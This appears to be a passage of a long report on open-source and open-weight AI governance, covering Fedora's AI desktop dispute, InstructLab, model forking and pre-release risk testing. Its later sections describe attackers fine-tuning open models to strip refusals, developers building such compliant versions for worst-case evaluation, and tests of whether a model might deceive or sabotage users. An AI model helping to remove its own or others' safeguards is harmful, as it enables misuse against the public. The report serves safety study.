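Messmer published a new version, *Fedora AI Developer Desktop Initiative (updated)*, on 19 May (Messmer, 2026). He no longer asked Fedora to build a long-term kernel or Nvidia's driver. People outside the project would build them, and Fedora would not vouch for the results by signing them with its own digital certificates. The list of products no longer included the CUDA images, though outsiders could still add proprietary software to Remix. The copy on the Fedora Project's wiki, *AI Developer Desktop Initiative*, adds that the work was not expected to change Fedora's policies on kernels, licences or AI-assisted contributions.

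These changes addressed most of the specific objections, and a Council member who had voted for the original plan wrote that he was happy with what he saw. Others asked why the initiative should include work that would happen outside Fedora and didn't have to follow its rules. The Council member replied that he would rather people did this work with Fedora's advice than alone.

The maintainer of Fedora's PyTorch package complained instead that "AI" was too vague to plan around. As an example of a concrete goal, he suggested that Fedora train every model it ships, using Fedora and suitably free material. Few current open-weight models would meet that goal. Fedora applies a similar principle to ordinary software, which it builds itself from source code.

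The discussion then drifted into a long argument about whether Fedora should carry several versions of the same software library, because AI programs often need a particular version. Messmer said the debate had kept him from the technical work, and he went back to it.

The Fedora Council had moved its deadline to 22 May, when its rules would have allowed a majority to ask Spaleta for a decision. He was the initiative's sponsor on the Council, so he would have ruled on a plan he had backed from the start. The ticket contains no such request. In July the Council closed the discussion without ruling on the desktop itself. It had concluded that the initiative process was ineffective and that Messmer's work should not go through it.

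The Council also halted the process for everyone else, except for three initiatives already under way. It explained that contributors lacked a good way to raise new ideas early, get respectful feedback and win the Council's support. A lot of work in Fedora happens out of sight until somebody asks for official approval, when critics can do little but object. The Council said it would decide whether to revive initiatives in some form after looking closely at a "sandbox" proposal, which is meant to bring new projects into the open earlier.

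Under the statement, Messmer can still ask the Council for permission to use Fedora's name and then submit the system to the steering committee for technical review. The Council says the work never required an initiative. An initiative would have officially backed the desktop as a priority and given its leader a vote, and many contributors evidently took that endorsement seriously.

### Hummingbird and Ubuntu

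In the same month the Council's vote collapsed, Red Hat announced another distribution aimed at AI, Fedora Hummingbird Linux, and released it through the Fedora Project. Like Messmer's desktop, it is a packaging project, and Red Hat designed it for people who build software with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Agents can download it anonymously, and they do much of its background maintenance under human oversight.

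Unlike Messmer, who had brought Fedora a plan, Red Hat brought a distribution that people could already download. The company builds Hummingbird on the same automated system as its commercial software images and intends to offer support through its paid subscriptions. Contributors could join in or ignore it. Red Hat's announcement quotes Spaleta's welcome but doesn't mention a Council vote, though there may have been one. The Council has authority over the use of Fedora's name, so it could presumably have objected to "Fedora Hummingbird", but it would have had much less power over the same software under a Red Hat name.

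Canonical, the company behind the Linux distribution Ubuntu, also has AI plans, which It's FOSS describes as "local-first", meaning that Ubuntu would run open-weight models on the user's own machine instead of sending requests to a paid cloud service. The site presents this as Canonical's decision, with no equivalent of the Fedora vote. The plan involves models more directly than Messmer's did, since Canonical would build features around weights that other companies have published, but it would have no say in how those companies train the next version.

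### What happens when a company gives up control

Some companies give up sole control of a project by donating it to a foundation. In *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, Osborne (2024) studied 43 AI software projects that companies had donated to the Linux Foundation, using the companies' technical pitches from before the donation, their blog posts from afterwards, a questionnaire and interviews. The companies donated largely because they expected benefits such as outside contributors, lower development costs or influence over industry standards. Individual developers inside the company often pushed for the donation and coordinated it.

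Companies use pitches and blog posts to make their best case, so these are better evidence of what companies hope for than of what they get. The sample also includes only projects that companies donated, so it can't show how those companies differ from others that considered a donation and decided against it.

Yue and Nagle tested one of these hopes by examining who contributed to PyTorch before and after Meta moved it to a foundation. They started from what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a chipmaker spends heavily on code that makes PyTorch run well on its chips. That code is of little use elsewhere, so if Meta later dropped support for those chips, the chipmaker would lose most of its investment. Fear of this might stop it from investing. A company that builds an app with PyTorch has less to fear because it relies on general features that Meta is unlikely to remove. If the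 theory is right, the move should have encouraged contributions from chipmakers more than from app developers.

Yue and Nagle collected the records of 4,138 people who contributed to PyTorch between April 2020 and September 2023. About a third worked for Meta, and Meta's staff made more than 70 per cent of all code changes. Another 964 worked for 72 important outside companies and made 7.19 per cent. Yue and Nagle then compared how different groups' contributions changed after the transfer, using a method called difference-in-differences, which is meant to remove trends that affected everyone. In some tests, the comparison group was occasional individual contributors.

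Participation by outside companies rose by about 25 per cent and stayed higher. The whole increase came from chipmakers, while app developers and cloud providers contributed about as much as before, as the hold-up theory predicts. Meta's contributions rose at first and then fell. The paper's abstract calls the fall a small decrease, but its introduction says contributions dropped sharply, so the size of the fall is unclear.

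The fall at Meta matters because the company did so much of the work. If the 25 per cent rise applied directly to the outside companies' share of code changes, it would add

0.25 × 7.19 ≈ 1.8

per cent to the project's total. Meta would cancel that out by cutting its own contributions by just

1.8 / 70 ≈ 2.6 per cent.

These sums count every code change equally, though some are more valuable than others. An outsider who adds support for a new chip may contribute something Meta would never have paid for. Still, a project that becomes independent of its sponsor can end up with less work done on it.

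The causal claim is uncertain. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the transfer, which gave every chipmaker a much stronger reason to support the leading AI software, whoever controlled it. Yue and Nagle partly address this by comparing PyTorch with TensorFlow, a rival that Google controls, and find the same pattern. But PyTorch was already the more popular of the two, so new investment might have gone there anyway. Some future board members also knew of the plan by the spring of 2022, which makes the timing of any effect less clear. The study covers only one transfer. Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation, although the paper states that the foundation had no role in the research.

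A foundation also doesn't guarantee that power will be widely shared. Osborne cites earlier research on OpenStack, a large cloud computing project in which about 10 per cent of the contributing companies made 80 per cent of the code changes. The Linux Foundation's boards also consist largely of companies. Moving PyTorch there gave Nvidia and AMD a vote, but it did little for unpaid contributors who disagreed with all the companies.

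### What a vote can block

The members who blocked Messmer's plan had the power to deny it Fedora's official backing, and he removed the most disputed parts to try to regain their support. Fedora kept its kernel policy and did not take on a second kernel.

The Council couldn't stop Messmer from building the system, because Fedora's free software licences allow it. He had published a preview before the vote, and in *Fedora AI Developer Desktop Initiative (updated)* he announced new versions named Cerulean, which he hosts outside Fedora. One of them, cerulean-cuda, provides the combination that drew the most objections, without Fedora's name or endorsement. Trying to prevent this would have undermined the principle that Council members were defending, and the Council encouraged him to continue.

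A vote also can't make a sponsor do something. Even if Fedora's contributors agree unanimously that Red Hat should put more people on kernel bugs, Red Hat can decline. The company could also cut the budget, move its staff to other work or launch its next distribution under its own brand. The main restraint on it is the prospect of losing contributors it doesn't pay. They can leave individually, as Mancera did, or together, as developers did when they forked CentOS, Terraform and Redis.

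Fedora's rules would work less well for releasing model weights. Wheeler and Hrončok changed their minds within about a week of voting, which did little harm because Fedora had not yet shipped anything. Even if it had, the project could have dropped the software from its next version. If the Council had instead been approving the release of weights, and someone had uploaded them when the objection period ended on 8 May, Hrončok's vote would have come too late to matter. A community that wanted a real say over weights would need to debate the release before the upload, and to wait long enough for people like Valentini to find out about the proposal.

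## Can a community develop a model without its sponsor?

Fedora's contributors could fight over Messmer's plan because they had an established process for proposing, reviewing and rejecting software changes. Nobody had an equivalent for forks of model weights when Red Hat and IBM introduced InstructLab in 2024. Red Hat complained that users had to pick the fork closest to their needs, and that most people lacked the skills to make their own. The AI Alliance, an industry group that includes both companies, says on its *InstructLab* project page that anyone with an idea first had to learn how to fork, train and refine a model.

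InstructLab asked people to contribute examples instead of weights. The model's upstream maintainers would train a new version on those examples, so outsiders could in principle change a model without forking it.

### From a few examples to a new model

A contributor wrote a short file of questions and answers and submitted it as a pull request, the usual way to propose a change on GitHub. Each file had a place in a taxonomy, a tree that sorts what a model should learn into knowledge, foundational skills such as mathematics and coding, and compositional skills, which combine the other two. Writing an email to staff about last quarter's results, for instance, takes some understanding of finance, some arithmetic and a formal style. Red Hat (2024) promised regular releases of models built from these contributions.

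Under *Triaging contributions*, the project's guide for reviewers, a team of triagers checked that each request was relevant and contained everything they and the approvers needed to evaluate it. In the process InstructLab outlined, a request that passed this manual check triggered a trial batch of synthetic data (training text written by a model). If either step revealed a problem, the request went back to the contributor. Otherwise, it went into the next model update.

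A handful of examples is far too little to train on, so a "teacher" model had to generate more. *LAB* (Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2024) describes how this was done with Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. For each skill, Mixtral wrote new questions modelled on the examples, discarded unsuitable ones, answered the rest and graded its own answers on a three-point scale. Earlier methods picked examples at random from the whole pool, which biased the teacher towards the kinds of text it was already most likely to write. LAB showed Mixtral examples from one task at a time so that unusual tasks were also covered. To teach knowledge, it also gave Mixtral a source document and had it check the answers against the text, so Mixtral could write training material on subjects it had never learned.

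The base model then trained on the new data in phases, starting with short factual answers, then longer ones along with foundational skills, and lastly compositional skills. Later phases included data from the earlier ones because a model trained only on new material tends to forget the old. Whoever ran the build then tried the model in a chat and uploaded it to Hugging Face.

InstructLab reviewers could read what people contributed, which is a real advance on comparing billions of numbers. But they had less control over what went into the model than a software maintainer has over code, because Mixtral wrote far more text from the few examples they accepted, and training blended that text with everybody else's. Contributions also affected only the last and cheapest part of training. IBM still chose the base model's architecture and nearly all the text it learned from.

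### How well the method worked

Sudalairaj and colleagues trained two base models on 1.2 million samples they had generated. They reported scores on MT-Bench, in which a strong model grades conversations out of ten. Labradorite-13B, built on Meta's Llama 2, scored 7.23, and Merlinite-7B, built on Mistral 7B, scored 7.66. The best existing fine-tunes of the same base models, both trained with GPT-4 as a teacher, scored 7.20 and 7.34. Matching them with an open-weight teacher was useful in 2024, partly because the owners of closed models typically forbid using the outputs to improve other models.

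The results probably overstate the method's benefits somewhat. The researchers used MT-Bench to decide which snapshot of each model to keep, then reported scores on the same test. They also listed Mistral's own chat model at 6.84. *Model Card for Granite-7b-lab* gives that score for the chat model's first version and lists the second at 7.6, a figure from Mistral. Merlinite leads the first version by 0.82 points but the second by only 0.06.

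The same card suggests that much depended on the base model. When IBM applied LAB to its own Granite 7B, again with Mixtral as the teacher, the resulting model scored only 6.69 on MT-Bench and about 52 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which Merlinite scored 65 per cent. The training data may have differed a little, but most of the gap presumably comes from the base models, which InstructLab's contributors had no way to improve. The LAB experiments also came before the public project and used the researchers' own taxonomy, so they couldn't show whether volunteers would supply good examples.

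### The community Granite model

InstructLab produced a community model, Granite-3.0-8b-lab-community. *Model Card for Granite-3.0-8b-lab-community* describes it as the first in a series for which the base model and all the added data would be public and anyone could repeat the build. Most sponsors offer less than this, although outsiders could repeat only the part that came after IBM's own training.

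According to its card, the model "has not undergone any safety alignment" and people could use it to generate disinformation or other harmful content. Mixtral had screened the synthetic questions and answers for safety, but the model got no dedicated training in how to handle harmful requests. The card for Granite-7b-lab has the same warning, so some of this may be standard wording. Still, Red Hat had promoted InstructLab as a way for the community to add safety guardrails through the taxonomy, and the project's first community model came out without safety training. Because volunteers choose what to work on, a project that relies on them will get safety training only if somebody takes responsibility for that work.

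InstructLab set out to give people an alternative to forks, but its main product, the community model, was itself a fork. Hugging Face lists it as a fine-tune of IBM's base model. IBM published its own chat version of Granite 3.0 separately. Few people seem to have used the community model, which had 178 downloads in a month at one undated count, while Granite-7b-lab had 10,466 at another.

On 2 September 2025, InstructLab announced that it would split up. The tools for generating synthetic data and for training would move to separate projects under a Red Hat team, and the software would serve mainly as a kit for developers who want to tune models. A week later, the taxonomy became read-only, so nobody could submit new examples. Of the project's six most popular code repositories, only the training library stayed open to changes.

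The announcement gives easier maintenance and faster development as the reasons. It doesn't include figures on how many contributions InstructLab had accepted or what the builds had cost, so it is hard to tell what went wrong, or whether the sponsors thought anything had. GitHub users forked the taxonomy about 1,300 times, so at least some people had been interested. InstructLab describes itself as led by Red Hat and IBM, and the contributors had no model of their own to continue with once the two companies changed direction. The remaining tools make forking easier by helping people make private versions of a model.

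### Why communities around models rarely last

InstructLab's sponsors had at least tried to organise a community, but most published models never attract one. For *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) collected the public records of 1,122,334 models on Hugging Face from May 2022 to December 2024. Only 94,997 of them, or 8.5 per cent, had received a comment or a proposed change. On average, activity around a model lasted 43 days and involved about two people.

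Those averages include many models that drew only one or two remarks, so they reveal little about the models people cared about. Choksi and colleagues therefore looked separately at models with at least 100 days of activity. Comments and contributors peaked at the start, fell steeply for about 50 days and then stayed low. The method accounts for some of this peak, because it counts each model's days from its first comment. But Choksi and colleagues also found that participation declined more consistently in larger communities than in smaller ones, whereas popular software projects usually last longer.

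Participants stayed interested in AI but moved from one model to the next, and Choksi and colleagues call such communities "nomadic". Hugging Face users posted 769 per cent more comments in the last three months of the study than in the first three. Among people who use MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips, discussion surged after each release and then shifted to a newer one. This turnover would be equivalent to a software project having a hostile fork every 50 days.

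People move on to new models partly because outsiders can contribute little to a finished one. They can correct the documentation but cannot improve the weights bit by bit, and a developer with limited computing power would usually rather train a new model than maintain an old one. Switching is also easy. Many programs can change models with a few edits, while replacing the framework beneath a website can take longer than building the site did. So the people who gather around a model are mostly users looking for help. On the page for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, one Hugging Face employee wrote 29 per cent of the comments.

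Geneformer, a model for analysing gene activity, was an exception. Outsiders proposed substantial technical changes to it, and its maintainer answered requests for data and code. Of the ten models with the most sustained participation, Choksi and colleagues rated only Geneformer as open in both how it was made and how people may use it. This fits the idea that people contribute more when they can see how a model was built, but it's only one case, and biologists working on the same problem have other reasons to stay in touch.

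Hugging Face's records also omit conversations held elsewhere. EleutherAI, the volunteer group behind the Pythia models, talks mostly on the chat service Discord. Linåker, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, partly fill this gap by interviewing 17 developers from 14 projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. They found no community-driven projects among the 250 most downloaded models that met their criteria, so they added some they already knew. The sample therefore can't show how common such projects are, but finding none in the first search suggests that they are rare among widely used models.

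Linåker and colleagues sort the 14 projects into five types:

- a single company
- a single research institute
- several research organisations working together
- volunteers with a non-profit sponsor
- volunteers with a company as sponsor

An institution backs each of the five types, and the interviews help explain why. People from different organisations readily share datasets, tests and training software, but they seldom train a model together, partly because companies keep their training methods secret. A developer at Ai2, the non-profit institute that makes OLMo, added that partners have to agree on their plans before work begins, because a collaboration changes which experiments the team runs. This makes it hard to accommodate a volunteer who joins halfway through with a good idea. Volunteer projects also struggle to get enough computing power.

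BLOOM, a large multilingual model from the BigScience Workshop, is good evidence that a large, scattered community can build a model if someone else pays for the computing. More than 1,000 people from 66 countries worked on it. Hugging Face coordinated the work, and the French government subsidised time on a public supercomputer.

### Leaving with code and leaving with weights

In open source software, people can credibly threaten to leave a sponsor because they can take the code with them, as they did with CentOS, Terraform and Redis.

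CentOS was a free rebuild of Red Hat's commercial Linux. In December 2020, Red Hat announced that it would end CentOS Linux 8 a year later, although users had expected support until 2029. Gregory Kurtzer, a founder of CentOS, started Rocky Linux as a replacement, and a hosting software company started AlmaLinux, which a non-profit now runs. In August 2023, HashiCorp put Terraform, a tool for managing cloud systems, under a licence that restricts competitors. Other companies continued the last open source version as OpenTofu. When the database company Redis made a similar change in March 2024, former contributors launched Valkey within about a week, with backing from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Redis offered an open source licence again the following year.

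The developers of OpenTofu and Valkey could begin work on the next version at once because they had the full source code of the last open version, people who understood it and companies willing to pay them. Rocky Linux and AlmaLinux were less independent because they wanted to match each new version of Red Hat's product. After Red Hat restricted public access to its source code in 2023, AlmaLinux stopped trying to make exact copies and settled for compatibility. So software forks can also depend on a sponsor's next release, but only if their developers choose to keep following it.

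Somebody who has downloaded a model's weights is in a weaker position when the releases stop. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) warn of a "dead end" much like the one Badani saw in forks. A developer may keep its next model private, as Meta did for a time, publish it on worse terms, or train it for purposes that don't suit a particular user. An organisation that relies on fine-tuning the latest release would have nothing new to fine-tune. It also couldn't retrain the old model on a different mixture of data or with a different design, because it never had the original data or the recipe.

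The old weights still work, as Lin and colleagues accept. Their holder can run them indefinitely and continue training them. Voss criticizes open weights in the personal essay *The Model You Cannot Fork* but also grants that a downloaded model doesn't disappear when a subscription ends.

An experiment in *Project Greenhouse* shows that further training can change a model quite deeply. Lin and colleagues had trained a model that reads text from left to right, and they wanted a version that could read in both directions. They didn't have the resources to start again, so they continued training from a late snapshot of the first run with a different objective. This took about 340 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, roughly a fifth of what the original run had needed. However, they had the original data and training schedule, which someone who had only downloaded the weights would lack.

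How bad the dead end is depends on how quickly an old model falls behind. Mozilla's figures have the length of task that open models can complete doubling every 3.9 months. If that continued for a year, the best new open model would handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(12 / 3.9) ≈ 8.4.

Fine-tuning might make up some of that difference, but probably not most of it. This hardly matters to a company that sorts invoices with a small model, because a model that can do the job today will still do it next year. But a company that sells a coding assistant would lose its customers.

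Such a company can also switch sponsors. The innovation arm of the Thai bank SCB has built its Typhoon models on base models from Mistral, Meta, Alibaba and Google, according to a summary by Linåker and colleagues. AI Singapore trained the first version of its SEA-LION model itself and built later ones on models from Meta and Google. Both groups keep their own data when they switch, and can use it to train the next base model. They would run out of new base models only if every developer of suitable models stopped publishing weights.

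That makes users less dependent on any one company but gives them little say in what a company does. Choksi and colleagues doubt that forking will ever give model communities the leverage it gives programmers, because people move to a newer model before a fork's community has time to organise. A software sponsor that loses its contributors loses people who did some of its work and may face a rival product made from its own code, whereas a sponsor of an open-weight model mostly loses users, many of whom paid it nothing. Losing them may still hurt a company like Alibaba, which hopes to sell them cloud computing. But they can influence the company only as customers who might leave, which gives them much less influence than Valkey's founders had.

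### What full openness adds

Lin and colleagues at the University of Waterloo propose fully open models as the solution. They define a fully open and "sovereign" model as one that others can derive from public data using public code, without any proprietary ingredients. Openness means that outsiders can get the materials, which is different from sovereignty, or control over the process. A company that trains a secret model from start to finish has full control but no openness. Outsiders can also have a public recipe but no control because they can't afford to run it.

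| Goal | With the weights alone | With the weights, data and training code |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using the model | Possible | Possible |
| Add knowledge or skills | Possible by fine-tuning | Possible by fine-tuning |
| Remove unsuitable data and retrain | Not possible | Possible, for the price of a new training run |
| Try another data mixture or design | Very limited | Possible, for the price of a new training run |
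| Build a larger successor | Only with a new recipe and data | Possible from the existing recipe, at a higher price |

To test whether a small group could do this, Lin and colleagues trained a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance, from scratch. It has about 3 billion parameters. Pre-training took roughly 1,600 hours of H100 time, or a little over eight days on a single eight-chip server, which would cost about $4,800 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour. On five standard sets of search queries, the reranker averaged 0.641, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The best of the fine-tuned rerankers in the comparison, most of which started from other developers' open weights, averaged 0.621, and OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.653.

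This is an impressive result for eight days on one server, but sorting search results is a narrow task. Lin and colleagues call it unrealistic to compete with industrial laboratories on general reasoning or coding. Voss cites an estimate of about $190 million for the final training run of Google's Gemini Ultra, some 40,000 times the Waterloo figure. Even at this small scale, the group's allotment of computing time wasn't enough for a second run from scratch. Anyone who finds a flaw in the data of a fully open model is free to remove it and retrain, but has to fund each new run.

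The project is also not completely independent of large companies. Some of its training data came from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and answers that Microsoft published. Lin and colleagues accept widely available datasets like this one as starting points, since nobody can trace every text back to its author. This seems reasonable, because Microsoft can't easily take back a dataset that many researchers have copied, though the group will still need somebody to produce newer datasets.

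OLMo brings full openness to general-purpose language models, so another laboratory could rebuild a version, audit what went into it or train a successor with the same methods. This is much closer to what Terraform's users had when they left HashiCorp. But Ai2 still makes most of the decisions. Outsiders see the recipe only once it is finished, and according to the Ai2 developer, a partner who wants to influence a model has to be involved before the experiments begin.

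Marin, a newer project, opens that earlier stage as well. It calls itself an "open lab" and conducts its research in public from the first day, as Linåker and colleagues describe. People propose changes through GitHub, and others review the code before it goes in. As with InstructLab, reviewers read text instead of weights. But Marin's contributors can propose changes to how the model first learns, while InstructLab's could only add examples at the end of training.

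Reviewers still can't tell from a proposed training recipe whether it will produce a better model. Someone has to train a model and test it, and small trial runs only partly predict the results of a large one. Whoever provides the chips therefore decides which ideas get tested at large scale. If Ai2 stopped work on OLMo, its users would have the data, the code and the right to continue, but they would need another sponsor to train the next version.

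## How does a company check a model that others will be able to change?

A company that trains the next version of a model also has to decide whether the model is safe to publish. Since the company can't recall the weights afterwards, it has to judge in advance what other people might turn the model into.

### Testing what an attacker could make

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated the potential for harm by measuring how often a model refuses dangerous requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that this measures only the released version, which an attacker can fine-tune until it stops refusing. The researchers tested OpenAI's gpt-oss on a set of written questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but a version they had modified scored higher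 than human experts.

A worst-case evaluation tests what a capable and hostile user could obtain by modifying the model. The developer makes such a version privately and measures how well it does on dangerous tasks. The result depends on how strong an attacker the developer has in mind. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish four groups:

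- ordinary users, who rely on tools and tricks that others have published
- skilled developers with a single machine
- professional teams that can fine-tune a whole model
- well-resourced actors with money, data and computing power comparable to the developer's

A developer can't ignore the last two groups, even though they are small. One professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and upload the result, which ordinary users can then download without needing any skill.

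### What a release adds

Once a developer has scored the modified model, it has to decide what score is too high. The usual approach is to consider marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines this as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness this way.

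Kapoor and colleagues break the analysis into six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. Next, the analyst gives evidence of the risk that open models add, estimates how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

They tried this on two kinds of misuse. They found little marginal risk from programs that search software for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and many of these models ran on a phone or laptop.

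The first of these findings no longer holds. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, an AI start-up's essay on release policy, notes that Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its closed Mythos Preview model had discovered thousands of previously unknown flaws and written working attacks without human guidance. Kapoor and colleagues had expected marginal risk to change as models and defences improved. An estimate of marginal risk therefore applies only to a particular model at a particular time.

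### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published its worst-case study in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss. The company's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three kinds of dangerous capability. In the study, Wallace and colleagues tested two of them, biology and cybersecurity. They left out the third, self-improvement, because they thought the model was nowhere near a dangerous level and that fine-tuning was unlikely to change this. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not train an equivalent model from scratch.

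OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests. The resulting model refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities. OpenAI also tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. To assess whether an attacker's version of gpt-oss would reach it, Wallace and colleagues compared that version with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. If the attacker's version was no better than o3, it was presumably below High too.

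In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It generally outscored the other open models in the comparison, though often by a small or uncertain margin. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3. Neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints, and no extra method the researchers tried improved the cybersecurity results by more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but did not significantly advance them. They say this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

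SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1. METR and others gave feedback on the study.

A real attacker might have done better than OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and that they gave the model only basic tools. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in dangerous work, so they measure only indirectly how much the model would help someone carry out an attack.

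The researchers compared a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned as an attacker might do it with rival open models that they had not fine-tuned. This would tend to exaggerate how much risk gpt-oss added, which makes the reassuring conclusion more convincing. But the study doesn't show how dangerous the rival models would be after modification, which the next developer would need to know to make a fair comparison.

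*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that scores on a test of practical biological knowledge were already high. OpenAI's gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's leading closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models were within five points of the estimate for human experts. Because several open models scored similarly, the results suggest that releasing gpt-oss added little risk, but they also raise concern about the total risk from open models.

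### Who has repeated the test

Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati leads, ran a similar test on its first models. It released the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that it withheld those of the lighter Inkling-Small until it had finished testing. The company says it made versions of both models that would comply with harmful requests, and found that they remained comparable to existing open models and gave no new help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

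The company also gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked at general misuse, Handshake AI at conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI at the most dangerous technical capabilities, and Apollo Research at whether the model might deceive or sabotage its users. None found that Inkling posed meaningfully more risk than existing open models.

Thinking Machines describes training its test versions to comply, but doesn't mention also training them to be as skilled as possible in dangerous fields, as OpenAI did. OpenAI attributed part of its model's improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing, so testing a model trained only to comply would catch some of what an attacker could gain, but would probably miss the rest.

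Few other developers seem to do even this much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes worst-case testing of open-weight models as uncommon. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing tests suit models that stay on a company's servers, and propose four "proportional" approaches that address the particular risks of open weights. Of the 37 families of open-weight models they reviewed, all released between January 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four standards, and most met none.

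Cost may be part of the reason. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the computing needed for fine-tuning makes such tests especially hard to run across thousands of models. This is an obstacle for a hosting platform or a small developer. The sponsor of a large model has less of an excuse, because it has already spent far more on training the model.

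Testing before release is especially important because a developer can do so little afterwards. According to Tse and colleagues, for example, Meta acknowledges in the second version of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, jointly developed the framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026. It applies only to open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match those of the best models anywhere. Its "red lines", outcomes that a developer must treat as unacceptable, come from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab.

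To decide how close a model is to a red line, a developer considers four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will use the model, and under what supervision
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm with it
- **Enabling capability:** what the model would let them do, including after fine-tuning
- **Societal resilience:** how well society could withstand and recover from the harm

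The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds that limit. A model that is too dangerous to publish one year could therefore become acceptable later if software companies improve their defences or DNA suppliers begin to check orders for dangerous sequences.

Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold for treating a capability as dangerous should be lower for open-weight models. If an open model and a closed one are equally good at finding security flaws, that capability is likely to cause more harm in the open one. Its developer can't watch for suspicious use and ban the user, as a closed model's developer can, and anyone with the skill can remove the model's refusals.

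The argument is sound, but the framework doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be. Companies place a model in one of three zones by making a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions, so two companies could apply the framework carefully to the same model and disagree.

| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for maliciously modified versions | Publishes the weights and documentation, and watches for reports of harm |
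| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra measures | Restricts access or releases the model in stages |
| Red | Crosses a red line | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights. A closed model can stay in this zone indefinitely while its developer checks customers' identities and filters their requests, but these measures stop working once the weights are public. Staging the release of a yellow model therefore only postpones the risk, unless the developer stops before publishing the weights or finds good evidence along the way that the model belongs in the green zone.

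The framework recommends the most intensive testing, with outside audits, for an open model that surpasses the best closed models, standardised tests for one that equals them, and simpler tests for one that is well behind. This is a sensible way to use limited resources, but as the best models improve, a model that is "well behind" in 2028 may be far more dangerous than anything available now, and a simpler test might not detect that it had crossed a red line.

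### GLM-5.3 and staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives larger and larger groups access to a model before publishing its weights. In their framework, Tse and colleagues offer GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, as a practical example. Z.ai helped write the framework, so the company is citing its own conduct as good practice.

GLM-5.3 was much better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, GLM-5.2, which gave Z.ai a reason for caution. ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in exploiting known software flaws. According to Z.ai figures reported by news.baeke.info (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on it, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Two of the best closed models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.0 and 76.5.

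Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before broadening access. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai reserved the most sensitive features for these partners and added safeguards meant to reject malicious requests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying the release of weights. Wagner is not fully independent, because he gave feedback on the framework and is thanked in it.

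Two weeks is no longer than Chinese developers often take anyway, according to RedMonk's figures. Z.ai had also made GLM-5.2 available to paying subscribers before publishing its weights, Dataconomy reports, without a comparable safety explanation. Staging therefore seems to have been little burden to Z.ai. The company also announced the two-week schedule before the evaluation was complete, which suggests that it expected the model to pass. The framework calls testing a maliciously modified version of a model a necessary step, but its account of the release doesn't mention such a test for GLM-5.3.

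In the meantime, security teams working with Z.ai used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, and the company set up a public ledger to track them. At the time of the announcement, Z.ai had disclosed only 53 and was keeping the other 2,383 confidential, presumably so that maintainers could fix them. But two weeks is not long to fix more than two thousand flaws, and once the weights were public, attackers could use the same model to look for them.

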